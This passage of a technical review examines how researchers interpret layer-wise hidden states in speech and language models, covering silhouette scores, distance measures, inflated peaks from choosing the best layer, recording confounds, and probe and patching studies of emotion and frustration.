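Even with trained models, the silhouette didn't show which attribute the clusters matched. On a dataset of house numbers, silhouettes were similar to those on other datasets, but the AMI between the clusters and the digits was only 3% to 12% for the four ResNet-50 models that hadn't been fine-tuned. Lowe and colleagues looked at the images and found that the clusters corresponded more to the digits' colour and font than to which digit was shown. Similarly, speech clusters that match the microphone instead of the accent could have high silhouettes.

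Their finding also concerns clusters found by an algorithm, and it may not hold for silhouettes of given labels. Repeated speakers are a particular difficulty, because Lowe and colleagues linked each image to 30 neighbours and Stuhlmann and Saxer had 50 clips per speaker. If the voices were well separated, all 30 links from a clip could go to other clips of the same speaker. The links would then give little information about how to arrange the speakers relative to one another, and a silhouette for accent could depend largely on where UMAP placed them.

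### Does training on angles justify cosine distance?

Figurski called Euclidean distance the wrong choice because the models were trained using dot products to compare embeddings. A dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them, so cosine distance, which uses only the angle, doesn't fully match this training either.

The argument for cosine is stronger for models trained directly on cosine similarity. In Parupudi's tests, most of these had well-spread embeddings, and no other measure was noticeably better than cosine. But E5-Mistral, which had this training, still had much of its variance in a few directions and benefited from other measures. Multilingual BERT's embeddings were well spread without such training. Checking the embeddings is therefore safer than relying on the training method. Some researchers instead choose cosine on empirical grounds,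 as Rautenstrauch and Ohler did for BRAS.

Training is a weak reason to use cosine distance on intermediate layers. wav2vec 2.0 is trained with cosine similarity, but between vectors calculated from the final layer's output, so its training doesn't directly require angles at layer 12 to reflect similarity. Even neighbouring layers can differ greatly. In XLSR-53, the largest average falls from 28,145 at layer 23 to 2 at layer 24, probably because the model normalises its hidden states at the end. Whisper is trained to predict text, so its training doesn't compare the angles between embeddings at any layer.

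A better argument for cosine at intermediate layers is that some models remove most of the information about a hidden state's length before the next layer's calculations. Whisper's encoder does this by normalising each hidden state, so ignoring length is reasonable there. Length still has an indirect effect, because each layer adds its output to the original hidden state, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

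The normalising step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can shrink or enlarge a rogue dimension. Cosine distance on the saved hidden states doesn't account for these weights. A researcher could instead save the vectors after this step, average them over each clip and compute the distances from those averages. The silhouette scores would then be based on the values that the next layer receives.

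## Choosing a layer: what a peak in the layer curve shows

Researchers often plot the same score across layers and use the peak to make a claim about the model, such as that it represents speaker identity at layer 6. But the highest of many noisy scores may be highest by luck, and a real peak may come from the recordings instead of the attribute.

### Forty-nine sets of hidden states

*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma-4-12B, an open Google model that accepts audio. Most language models that accept audio first pass it through a separate speech network. Gemma-4-12B instead cuts the audio into 40-millisecond pieces and turns each piece into a vector with a single linear step, so only its 48 layers combine information from different moments. Counting the input to the first layer as layer 0 gives 49 sets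 of hidden states to compare.

Rahul and colleagues used 4,620 clips of clean read English from 462 speakers in the TIMIT corpus. At every layer, they averaged each clip's hidden states and trained linear probes to predict the speaker, the speaker's recorded sex and the speaker's dialect region (one of eight). They used five-fold cross-validation, and for sex and dialect no speaker appeared in both the training and test data. The speaker probe was tested on new clips from speakers in its training data, because a probe can't identify a speaker it wasn't trained on.

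| Attribute | Peak layer | Score at peak | Standard deviation across folds | Baseline | Layers scoring at least 95% of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identity | 6 | 0.997 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 3–8 |
| Recorded sex | 8 | 0.998 | 0.0035 | 0.414 | 1–33 |
| Dialect region | 10 | 0.252 | 0.0230 | 0.035 | 8–10 |

The speaker score is accuracy, and the other two are F-scores averaged over classes. The baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer.

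If we look only at the peaks, the model seems to encode speaker identity first, then sex, then dialect. But the ranges in the last column don't support placing sex in that order, because its range covers both of the others. The ranges for speaker identity and dialect share only layer 8, so there is better evidence that dialect peaks later than speaker identity. Rahul and colleagues warn that small cross-validation fluctuations can change which of the 49 scores is highest, and they describe the order as coarse.

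Large differences between layers are much safer to interpret. Speaker accuracy fell from 99.7% at layer 6 to 1.6% at layer 24 and 0.4% at layer 48, a drop much larger than the variation between folds. The result for sex in the deepest layers is less clear. The paper gives a score of 0.998 at layer 48, but its reported range ends at layer 33, which means layer 34 scored below 0.948. Both can be true only if the score fell and then recovered.

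### What a near-peak range measures

Rahul and colleagues found the range by starting at the peak and extending it in both directions while the score stayed at or above 95% of the peak. For speaker identity the cut-off is 0.947, which layers 3 to 8 all meet, so any of them would serve almost equally well.

They also reported the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak, where the standard error is the standard deviation across folds divided by √5. For speaker identity the standard error is only 0.0004, and no layer before 6 was that close to the peak. Layer 6 may therefore be slightly better than layer 5, but the difference hardly matters.

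By contrast, the range for dialect is less precise than it looks, because 5% of such a low score is only 0.013, about half the standard deviation across folds. Layers just outside the range could easily fall inside it with other speakers.

Comparing two layers fold by fold is more informative than either rule. Suppose the scores for the five folds are 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.28 at layer 10, and exactly 0.01 lower at layer 9. The means, 0.252 and 0.242, differ by less than one standard error, yet layer 10 scored higher for every group of speakers. Rahul and colleagues used the same folds at every layer, so their results can be compared this way.

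### How much the best layer overstates its score

Suppose all L layers have the same true score μ, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the highest score is then

μ + m_L × σ,

where m_L is the average of the largest of L standard normal errors. It is about 1.95 for 24 layers and 2.24 for 49. If every layer's true accuracy is 80% and σ is 2 points, the best of 24 layers will score about 83.9% on average and the best of 49 about 84.5%.

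The excess grows slowly with the number of layers. Figures in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) correspond to an excess of 0.56σ for two candidates, 1.54σ for ten and 2.25σ for fifty.

On a flat curve, a second study with new speakers would pick the same layer only one time in 24, or one time in 49, but the two studies' peak scores could still be very similar. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) shows this with a simple model of 2,981 possible analyses, each of 100 observations, where the true value is 0. The result of an analysis chosen in advance has a standard deviation of 0.100. The highest result averages 0.354 and has a standard deviation of only about 0.033, so repeated studies would keep reporting roughly 0.35 while almost never choosing the same analysis. Two laboratories that report equally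 high peaks have therefore not confirmed the height. Finding the same layer with different speakers is better evidence, because this would rarely happen by chance on a flat curve.

In practice, errors at different layers are correlated. Researchers normally score all layers on the same clips, and each layer builds on the one before, so an unusual speaker tends to affect many layers together. If every pair of layers has the same error correlation ρ, one can write each error as √(1 − ρ) times an independent error, plus a term shared by all layers. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives this decomposition. The shared term moves the whole curve up or down and averages to zero, so the expected excess shrinks to √(1 − ρ) × m_L × σ.

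| Correlation between layers | Best of 24 | Best of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95σ | 2.24σ |
| 0.5 | 1.38σ | 1.58σ |
| 0.9 | 0.62σ | 0.71σ |

Neighbouring layers are usually more alike than distant ones, so a single correlation is only a rough guide.

### The effect on real layer curves

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in six models of EEG, the electrical activity that scalp electrodes record. They probed each model's layers on three datasets, once with trained weights and once with random weights, which gave 36 curves. For each curve, they chose the layer with the best validation score and reported that layer's score on separate test data.

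Choosing the layer on the test data instead of the validation data would have raised the reported peaks by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. Part of this difference is luck in the test scores, and the rest is because the layer that did best on the validation data is not always the best one.

In nine of the 36 curves, a middle layer beat the final layer only when the researchers chose it on the test data. For one model on an Alzheimer's dataset with only four people in the test set, the best middle layer appeared to be 0.006 better than the final layer, but the layer chosen on validation data was 0.139 worse.

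The middle layer kept its advantage in 11 curves. The largest advantage was 0.202. The same network with random weights had a similar curve, so this peak was real but came from the network's design rather than its training. A random-weight copy would be an equally useful comparison for speech models.

The effect can also be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and found that the highest score exceeded the score with held-out layer selection by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

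### Choosing on some speakers and reporting on others

For a speech probe, a researcher can avoid the selection effect by dividing the speakers into three groups:

1. Train a probe at every layer on the first group.
2. Choose the layer with the best score on the second group.
3. Report that layer's score on the third group.

Rotating the groups' roles lets every speaker contribute to the reported score. A silhouette score involves no training, so two groups are enough, one for choosing the layer and one for computing the score at that layer. TORGO, for example, could be split into one group of four patients and four controls and another of four patients and three controls.

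Any luck that raised the chosen layer's score in the second group doesn't carry over to the third, so the reported score is not inflated. Biau points out that researchers can lose this protection if they repeatedly return to the held-out data and change the analysis in response. In a clustering study, they might try another pooling method or distance measure after seeing the third group's result.

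This procedure gives a fair score, but it doesn't necessarily identify one best layer. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed layers 29 to 36 of a language model to predict whether the code it was about to write would pass its tests. Mean validation scores were almost equal across the layers, ranging from 0.873 to 0.878, where guessing scores 0.5. Across 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks, the procedure chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in eight, and each of the remaining five layers at least twice. The average score on held-out tasks was 0.881, with a narrow margin of error.

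All 50 splits reused the same tasks, so the choice might vary even more with new tasks. Layer 29 was also the earliest layer Di Cicco saved, so the model's best layer could be earlier.

If a recording confound runs through all three groups, the procedure may reliably choose the layer that best separates the microphones.

### Do ARI, NMI and the silhouette choose the same layer?

Stuhlmann and Saxer compared layers of Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R (its multilingual relative) and Whisper. They scored k-means clusters and used SVCCA to find the combination of hidden-state coordinates that correlates most strongly with the speaker labels. They also used the search program Optuna to find how many layers are needed for the best speaker identification. The table shows results for the original models, except for the Optuna results, which are for models fine-tuned to identify speakers.

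| Model | SVCCA highest | ARI and NMI highest | Silhouette | Optuna's number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | layers 1–5 | layer 8 | falls after layer 6 | 7 |
| XLS-R | layers 1–5 | layers 3–4 | fairly flat, lower in layers 10–18 | 3 |
| Whisper | layer 13 | level from layer 7 | flat | 16 |

ARI and NMI peak at the same layers, which is unsurprising because both compare the same k-means clusters with the same speaker names. In Wav2Vec 2.0, the silhouette score is already falling where ARI and NMI peak, and in the other two models it is too flat to identify a best layer. In the fine-tuned Wav2Vec 2.0, the silhouette score is highest at layer 24, where SVCCA is lowest.

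SVCCA can also be high when a model barely distinguishes speakers. The study used the maximum correlation, which depends on only one combination of coordinates. If one coordinate encoded only whether the speaker was a man or a woman, it would correlate perfectly with a matching combination of speaker labels, and the score would be 1 even if all the women had identical embeddings.

The layers Optuna selected for Wav2Vec 2.0 and XLS-R are close to the ARI peaks. But two layers picked at random from 24 are within two layers of each other about one time in five, so a near match is weak evidence. The search also doesn't measure the same thing as ARI, because fine-tuning can change what each layer contains.

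Stuhlmann and Saxer plotted the embeddings of 10 of their 50 speakers at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 24. In the original Wav2Vec 2.0, the speakers formed distinct clusters at layer 5 and overlapped increasingly from layer 10 onwards. The plots can't confirm the ARI peak at layer 8 because they skip that layer. They also show only ten speakers, who are easier to separate than 50. The paper describes a "strong alignment" between its methods, particularly in the early layers. Its results do support the broader conclusion that early layers separate speakers better than late ones in the original Wav2Vec 2.0 and XLS-R, but not in Whisper.

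### Speaker information in deep layers

Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested the common view that the final layers of speech models hold linguistic content and little about the speaker. Their paper, *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, covers 11 models from four families. The researchers trained a small network with one hidden layer to identify 1,327 speakers, chose each model's best layer on 23,603 validation clips and tested it on 200 others.

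| Model | Layers | Chosen layer for speaker | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six smaller models | 12 | 0–3 | 75.0–84.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0-Large | 24 | 19 | 96.5% |
| HuBERT-Large | 24 | 3 | 95.0% |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Large | 24 | 4 | 96.5% |
| WavLM-Large | 24 | 3 | 99.5% |
| HuBERT-XLarge | 48 | 6 | 95.0% |

Only wav2vec 2.0-Large peaks in a deep layer. The main evidence against the common view is that speaker accuracy in several of the larger models fell in the middle layers and rose again later, which a list of peak layers would miss. Speaking rate was also easiest to predict from the last layer in three of the five larger models. These results contradict the strict claim that final layers contain only linguistic content, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that speaker identity is usually easiest to read in early layers.

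Gemma-4-12B showed no such recovery, and its speaker accuracy was near chance at the last layer. It is a different kind of model, and the probes differed too. Rahul and colleagues used a linear probe with about eight training clips per speaker, while Chiu and colleagues used a more flexible one with about 160. The linear probe could therefore have missed some speaker information in Gemma's deep layers.

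In 24-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0, the best layer for speaker identity was layer 8 by ARI in one study and layer 19 by probe accuracy in the other. The versions may also differ in training, because Stuhlmann and Saxer list speech recognition as the training objective of theirs. A statement such as "speaker identity is in layer 8" is therefore incomplete without the measure and the exact version of the model.

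Choosing the best layer by validation accuracy inflated its score only slightly because the validation set was large. At 96% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.13 points for the 23,603 validation clips and 1.4 points for the 200 test clips, assuming the clips are independent. If all 25 sets of hidden states (layers 0 to 24) were equally good and had independent errors, choosing the best one would inflate its score by about 0.25 points on the validation set and 2.7 points on the test set.

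Recording confounds are a more serious concern. Chiu and colleagues split the data by clip, and their dataset combines seven corpora. A speaker's clips probably share a corpus and often a microphone and room, so the recovery in deep layers could partly reflect recording conditions. The problem is clearer for emotion, because every clip in the two corpora that make up 84% of the dataset is labelled "neutral". A probe could label all those clips correctly just by recognising the corpus, which may partly explain why emotion accuracy stayed fairly stable from the first layer to the last.

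### When several measures peak together

*Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment* argues that the choice of layer is more reliable because probe accuracy, mutual information and the silhouette agree near layer 13. This agreement does make some errors less likely, such as a peak caused by how the probe was trained or by a change in the scale of the hidden states between layers. But the same recording confound can affect all measures that use the same clips and labels.

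For example, suppose all patients used a headset and all controls used a table microphone. Suppose also that dysarthria shifts a clip by 1 unit along one direction in the hidden states at every layer, while the headset's effect along that direction changes with depth. Within each group, the clips' positions along that direction follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups are equal in size.

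| Layer | Dysarthria effect | Headset effect | Gap between groups | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy if everyone used the same device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 77% | 69% |
| Middle | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 96% | 69% |
| Late | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 89% | 69% |

Mutual information and the silhouette also rise as the gap grows, so all three measures would peak in the middle layer. If everyone were recorded on the same device, all three curves would be flat. The peak shows where the headset has the most effect and gives no information about where the model represents dysarthria.

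The measures can also share chance errors. There are only 15 speakers, so if one control's embeddings happen to lie near the patients' at most layers but not at layer 13, that control could help create a peak there in every measure.

A second set of speakers would test for this kind of luck, and a second corpus recorded under different conditions would also test for a confound. Without new recordings, plotting TORGO's dysarthria curves separately for each of the two microphones would show whether the peak near layer 13 depends on the difference between them.

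## Emotion and frustration: readable information, weak clusters and unused signals

A layer with a very low silhouette score can still separate two classes almost perfectly. Suppose a hidden state has 1,024 coordinates and the clips come from two classes of equal size. Within each class, every coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The class means are 4 apart in the first coordinate and identical in the other 1,023.

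A linear classifier needs only the first coordinate. The best threshold is halfway between the means, 2 standard deviations from each. Since each class is normally distributed, the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

The silhouette uses all 1,024 coordinates. When two clips belong to the same class, their difference in each coordinate has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Their expected squared distance is 2 × 1,024 = 2,048, so a is about √2,048 = 45.25. For clips from different classes, the gap between the means adds 4² = 16, so b is about √2,064 = 45.43. The silhouette is then (45.43 − 45.25)/45.43, or about 0.004.

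| Coordinates | Linear classifier | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.7% | 0.18 |
| 128 | 97.7% | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 97.7% | 0.004 |

When the gap δ is small compared with the noise, the silhouette is roughly δ²/(4V), where V is the within-class variance summed over the coordinates (here, 1,024). Adding coordinates unrelated to the attribute raises V and lowers the score without removing any information.

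Even a silhouette score of 0.004 can be far above chance. With 500 independent clips per class, shuffling the labels would usually give a score within 0.0001 of zero. Only about 2.3% of clips have a negative silhouette, and they are roughly the ones the classifier gets wrong.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022) describes how Euclidean distances tend to become nearly equal in high dimensions, with exceptions such as data in which a few underlying factors drive all the coordinates. In *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025), cluster scores tracked the true groups better as informative dimensions were added, but worse beyond a certain point. The paper tentatively attributes this decline to the shrinking contrast between distances.

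### Two clusters and 28 emotion labels

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, found that hidden states clustered weakly by emotion, though the emotion labels could be read from those same states. They studied seven open text models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used 36,308 single-label Reddit comments from GoEmotions, which labels each comment with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral.

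Each model received a comment and a prompt to name the comment's emotion. Iyer and colleagues saved the hidden state at the last input position in every layer and scaled it to length 1. They ran k-means with 28 clusters and measured the AMI between the clusters and the labels. Each model's highest AMI came from a late layer and was only 0.171 to 0.213.

At each model's best layer, they also tried every number of clusters from 2 to 35. The silhouette score was highest at two clusters in all seven models, and those clusters mostly corresponded to positive and negative emotion. Among comments labeled positive or negative, the split matched the label 78% to 84% of the time, with the two labels weighted equally. Neutral and ambiguous comments didn't fit the split neatly.

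The AMI between this split and the positive and negative labels was 0.25 to 0.35. AMI can be this low even when the pattern is clear. For example, a split that puts 80% of each of two equal classes on the correct side has an AMI of only about 0.28.

The silhouette score is highest with two clusters, but this is weaker evidence about the models than the clusters' match with positive and negative labels. Neutral comments make up 35% of the data, while only 39 comments express grief, and silhouette scores are often highest with too few clusters when groups are this unequal. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance may have affected the clusters, but they didn't repeat the full analysis with balanced classes.

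The hidden states also contained more structure than a two-way split. The averages of the 28 label groups varied along the equivalent of 8 to 12 dimensions. With 28 clusters, two comments with the same label shared a cluster 14% to 18% of the time. Two comments with different emotions from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, shared one 5% to 6% of the time, and two with emotions from different families about 3% of the time. This pattern was less consistent when the researchers changed both the clustering algorithm and the distance measure.

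Some of the mixing may come from the labels. Fear and nervousness were one of the three most frequently mixed pairs in every model, and human annotators agreed relatively poorly on nervousness.

### How the prompt and position change AMI

Before the main experiment, Iyer and colleagues compared ways of getting one embedding per comment from the smallest Llama model. The table gives the AMI at the best layer:

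| Input and position | AMI with 28 labels | AMI with 4 sentiment labels |
|---|---|---|
| Comment without a prompt | 0.106 | 0.056 |
| Prompt and comment, last position | 0.171 | 0.129 |
| Prompt and comment, mean over the comment | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Prompt and comment, mean over everything | 0.042 | 0.003 |

Mean pooling, the usual choice in speech studies, would have made the clusters appear almost unrelated to sentiment. Clusters at the last position match sentiment more closely, but the model is about to answer at that point, so they may partly reflect its upcoming answer. They don't necessarily show how the model organises comments when nobody asks about emotion.

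### What linear probes recovered

Iyer and colleagues then trained linear probes on the hidden states from each model's best clustering layer. They used 70% of the comments for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. The scores are macro F1, the F1 score averaged over classes. The last column can be calculated from the number of neutral comments.

| Labels | Clusters needed for 95% of the highest AMI | Probe, macro F1 | Always answering "neutral" |
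|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions, including neutral | 13–17 | 0.360–0.404 | 0.02 |
| 7 emotion families | 3–6 | 0.514–0.556 | 0.07 |
| 4 sentiments | 2–4 | 0.623–0.654 | 0.13 |

The 28-way probes made many mistakes, but they recovered far more information than a positive–negative split could provide. Their overall scores don't show that every fine distinction is readable, because a probe can score well overall and still confuse fear with nervousness. A probe trained only on those two labels would test whether that distinction is readable.

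The probes also scored higher than the models' own answers, which had a macro F1 of 0.055 to 0.289 when the prompt listed all 28 labels. Each probe learned the annotators' habits from about 25,000 labelled comments, while the models had only the prompt, so the difference may only partly reflect information that the models failed to use.

### Frustrated and neutral versions of the same clip

Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested whether voice models notice when a user sounds frustrated. They prepared a neutral and a frustrated wording of 353 tasks, such as maths problems and science questions. A speech synthesiser then read each version in a neutral and a frustrated voice, giving four clips per task.

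The hidden-state experiments used the two clips with neutral wording. Both clips in a pair have the same words and the same synthetic speaker, and synthetic speech has no differences in microphone or room. This avoids the recording confounds that affect TORGO and the multilingual emotion corpora.

The clips did differ in length. The frustrated clip was shorter in 234 of the 353 pairs, so a probe that always called the shorter clip frustrated would be right 66% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore used a length-balanced accuracy:

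A = (accuracy when the frustrated clip is shorter + accuracy when it is longer) / 2.

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the probe scores the frustrated clip higher. A probe that used only length would always be right in one group and always wrong in the other, so A would be 0.5.

They trained linear probes on two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio-7B, and kept both clips of a task in the same fold. They then repeated the test after regressing out clip length and 18 acoustic features, including pitch, loudness and the rate at which new sounds begin. To do this, they used linear regression to predict each hidden-state coordinate from those measurements, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on the residual.

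| Hidden states | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni, residual | MiMo-Audio | MiMo-Audio, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder, middle layer | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Language model, audio positions, middle layer | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Language model, answer position, last layer | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Most of these values have a margin of error of about 0.05, so MiMo-Audio's results at the answer position are consistent with chance. The 18 acoustic features alone scored 0.67, about the same as the audio encoders.

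Cluster scores would probably not have revealed a signal this weak. In the 1,024-coordinate example, class means only 0.62 apart would be enough for a paired accuracy of 0.67, but the silhouette would be about 0.0001.

### Why a residual can score higher

Regressing out the acoustics raised the scores at the audio positions of both language models, possibly because pitch and loudness vary between tasks and speakers for reasons unrelated to frustration. Removing this variation can make a small remaining signal easier to detect.

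But the subtraction can also create a signal. Suppose one coordinate records a speaker's usual pitch and doesn't change when the speaker is frustrated. Measured pitch equals the usual pitch in neutral clips and is 0.4 semitones higher in frustrated ones. Because speakers differ by much more than 0.4 semitones, the regression predicts the coordinate almost exactly from measured pitch. With equal numbers of neutral and frustrated clips, the prediction is about 0.2 too low for neutral clips and 0.2 too high for frustrated ones, so subtracting it leaves residuals of about 0.2 and −0.2. A probe could now identify frustration from a coordinate that originally carried no information about it.

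This may not have happened in the study, but the rise from 0.60 to 0.66 is not clear evidence that the hidden states contain more information than the acoustic features. A safer test would be to train one probe on the 18 features and another on the features and hidden states together. If the combined probe did better on new tasks, the hidden states would contain useful information that the features lack.

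### What the models reported

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to ignore the words and label each clip's tone as neutral or frustrated. During the hidden-state test, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled none of the 353 frustrated-voice clips as frustrated, and one of the neutral ones. MiMo-Audio labelled 11 of the frustrated-voice clips as frustrated, and 9 of the neutral ones.

The tone was mild but audible. Ten people who heard 15-second excerpts from 50 of the tasks were right 65.3% of the time, while the eight models in the wider study scored 48% to 50% on the same excerpts. The two open models could label stronger emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni classified 73% of clips of strong acted anger as frustrated, and MiMo-Audio classified 97% that way. Neither model gave that label to any neutral clip from the same corpus.

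*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports a similar gap for several kinds of vocal information. In every model tested, the audio encoder represented this information strongly, but the models differed in how they used it later.

In the frustration study, however, the probe and the model had different tasks. The probe's accuracy depended on which of two matched clips it scored higher, while the model had to label each clip separately. A frustrated voice might raise the model's score for "frustrated" in every pair without raising it enough to change the label.

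A model may also respond to a tone that it doesn't label correctly. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, one of the six proprietary models in the study, almost never labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated when the wording was neutral, yet its task accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher with that voice. This was the only one of 24 effects on accuracy that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

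### From the hidden state to the answer

*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) examines what happens between the hidden state and the answer. Five models classified speech as happy, sad, angry or neutral by choosing A, B, C or D. The clips came from two acted English corpora, CREMA-D and the much smaller VESUS, which has ten speakers.

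A language model gives every possible next word or letter a score, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates in its final hidden state. Peng and Nuchged compared three accuracies at the point where the model chose its letter:

- The accuracy of the model's own answer.
- The accuracy of a linear classifier that sees only the scores for A, B, C and D.
- The accuracy of a linear probe that sees the whole hidden state.

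They tested both classifiers on new speakers. These are the results for CREMA-D:

| Model | Own answer | From the four scores | From the whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 39.9% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Across both corpora, the models' answers were right 47.4% of the time on average, and the full probes were right 75.2% of the time. Most of Qwen2-Audio's loss on CREMA-D came from how it chose between the four scores. One cause is a bias toward certain options. Peng and Nuchged estimated this bias without using emotion labels and adjusted the scores to cancel it, which improved the models' accuracy by 1 to 14 points in all ten combinations of model and corpus.

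That correction can't recover most of Phi-4-MM's loss, because its four scores contain little information about emotion. The choice depends only on differences between the scores, which reflect three directions in the hidden state, so information in other directions can't directly affect the choice at that point. However, part of the full probe's advantage may come from having thousands of inputs to fit instead of three.

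### Testing use by replacing part of a hidden state

Suppose two models have identical hidden states with two coordinates, one for the words and one for the tone. One model computes its answer from both coordinates, and the other uses only the words. Silhouette scores, ARI and probe accuracy are the same for both models because they depend only on the hidden states and labels. Changing the tone coordinate and running the rest of each model reveals the difference, because the answer can change only in the model that uses tone. Switching off emotion neurons, as Zhao and colleagues did, is a similar intervention.

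Peng and Nuchged took pairs of clips in which the same person spoke the same sentence with different emotions. At a layer near the end of the model, they replaced part of one clip's hidden state with the corresponding part from the other:

new state = h + P(h′ − h).

Here h is the original hidden state, h′ is the hidden state from the other clip, and P keeps only the chosen directions. If h is (1, 5), h′ is (4, 9) and P keeps the second coordinate, the new state is (1, 9). The model then continues from this new state to produce an answer.

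They replaced the four directions that determine the scores for A, B, C and D, or four directions outside these that best separated the emotions in the training data. As controls, they replaced four random directions or the entire hidden state. The second column shows how accurately a probe identified emotion from three of the four outside directions. The other columns show how often each replacement changed the answer on CREMA-D.

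| Model | Probe on outside directions | Answer directions | Outside directions | Random directions | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.9% | 33.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.8% | 36.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 94.0% | 11.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 88.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 82.3% | 19.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Phi-4-MM | 66.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 27.4% |

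A probe could identify emotion accurately from directions outside the answer directions, but replacing these outside directions rarely changed the answer. In Qwen2-Audio, replacing them altered the hidden state more than twice as much as replacing the answer directions did, so a smaller change doesn't explain the weak effect. That explanation is harder to rule out for Qwen2.5-Omni, where replacing the outside directions altered the hidden state less than half as much as replacing the answer directions did.

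The result also depends on the layer. Peng and Nuchged repeated the test at eight layers of Qwen2-Audio and counted how often the answer changed to the other clip's emotion. At layer 20, replacing either the answer directions or the outside directions caused this change about 1.4 percentage points more often than the random replacement did. At layer 31, the difference was 50 points for the answer directions and 0.6 for the outside directions.

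Counting changed answers can miss smaller effects. Replacing the outside directions at layer 20 moved the final scores towards the other clip's emotion, but usually not enough to change the answer. Replacing the whole state had a much larger effect in every model, so emotion information could also influence the answer through directions that the researchers didn't select. The experiment shows only that these four directions had little influence on the answers near the end of the model, not that the model ignores all emotion information outside its answer directions.

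### Acoustic cues that belong to the emotion

CREMA-D's angry clips are on average 13.7 decibels louder than its sad ones. A random angry clip would be louder than a random sad one 98% of the time. A probe could therefore do well on some emotions using little more than loudness.

Peng and Nuchged equalised the loudness of every clip and ran the models again. The accuracy of probes on the outside directions changed by at most 2.2 points. They also removed the part of these hidden-state directions that 20 acoustic measures could predict, using a method that can capture curved relationships. Accuracy fell to between 35% and 75% across the two corpora, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

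The drop in accuracy doesn't separate emotion from acoustics. People often express anger by speaking loudly, so removing everything that loudness predicts also removes some of the information about anger. The remaining accuracy may depend on acoustic properties that the 20 measures missed, and subtraction can add information to the residual, as in the pitch example. A residualised score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the hidden states reveal about emotion beyond simple acoustic cues.
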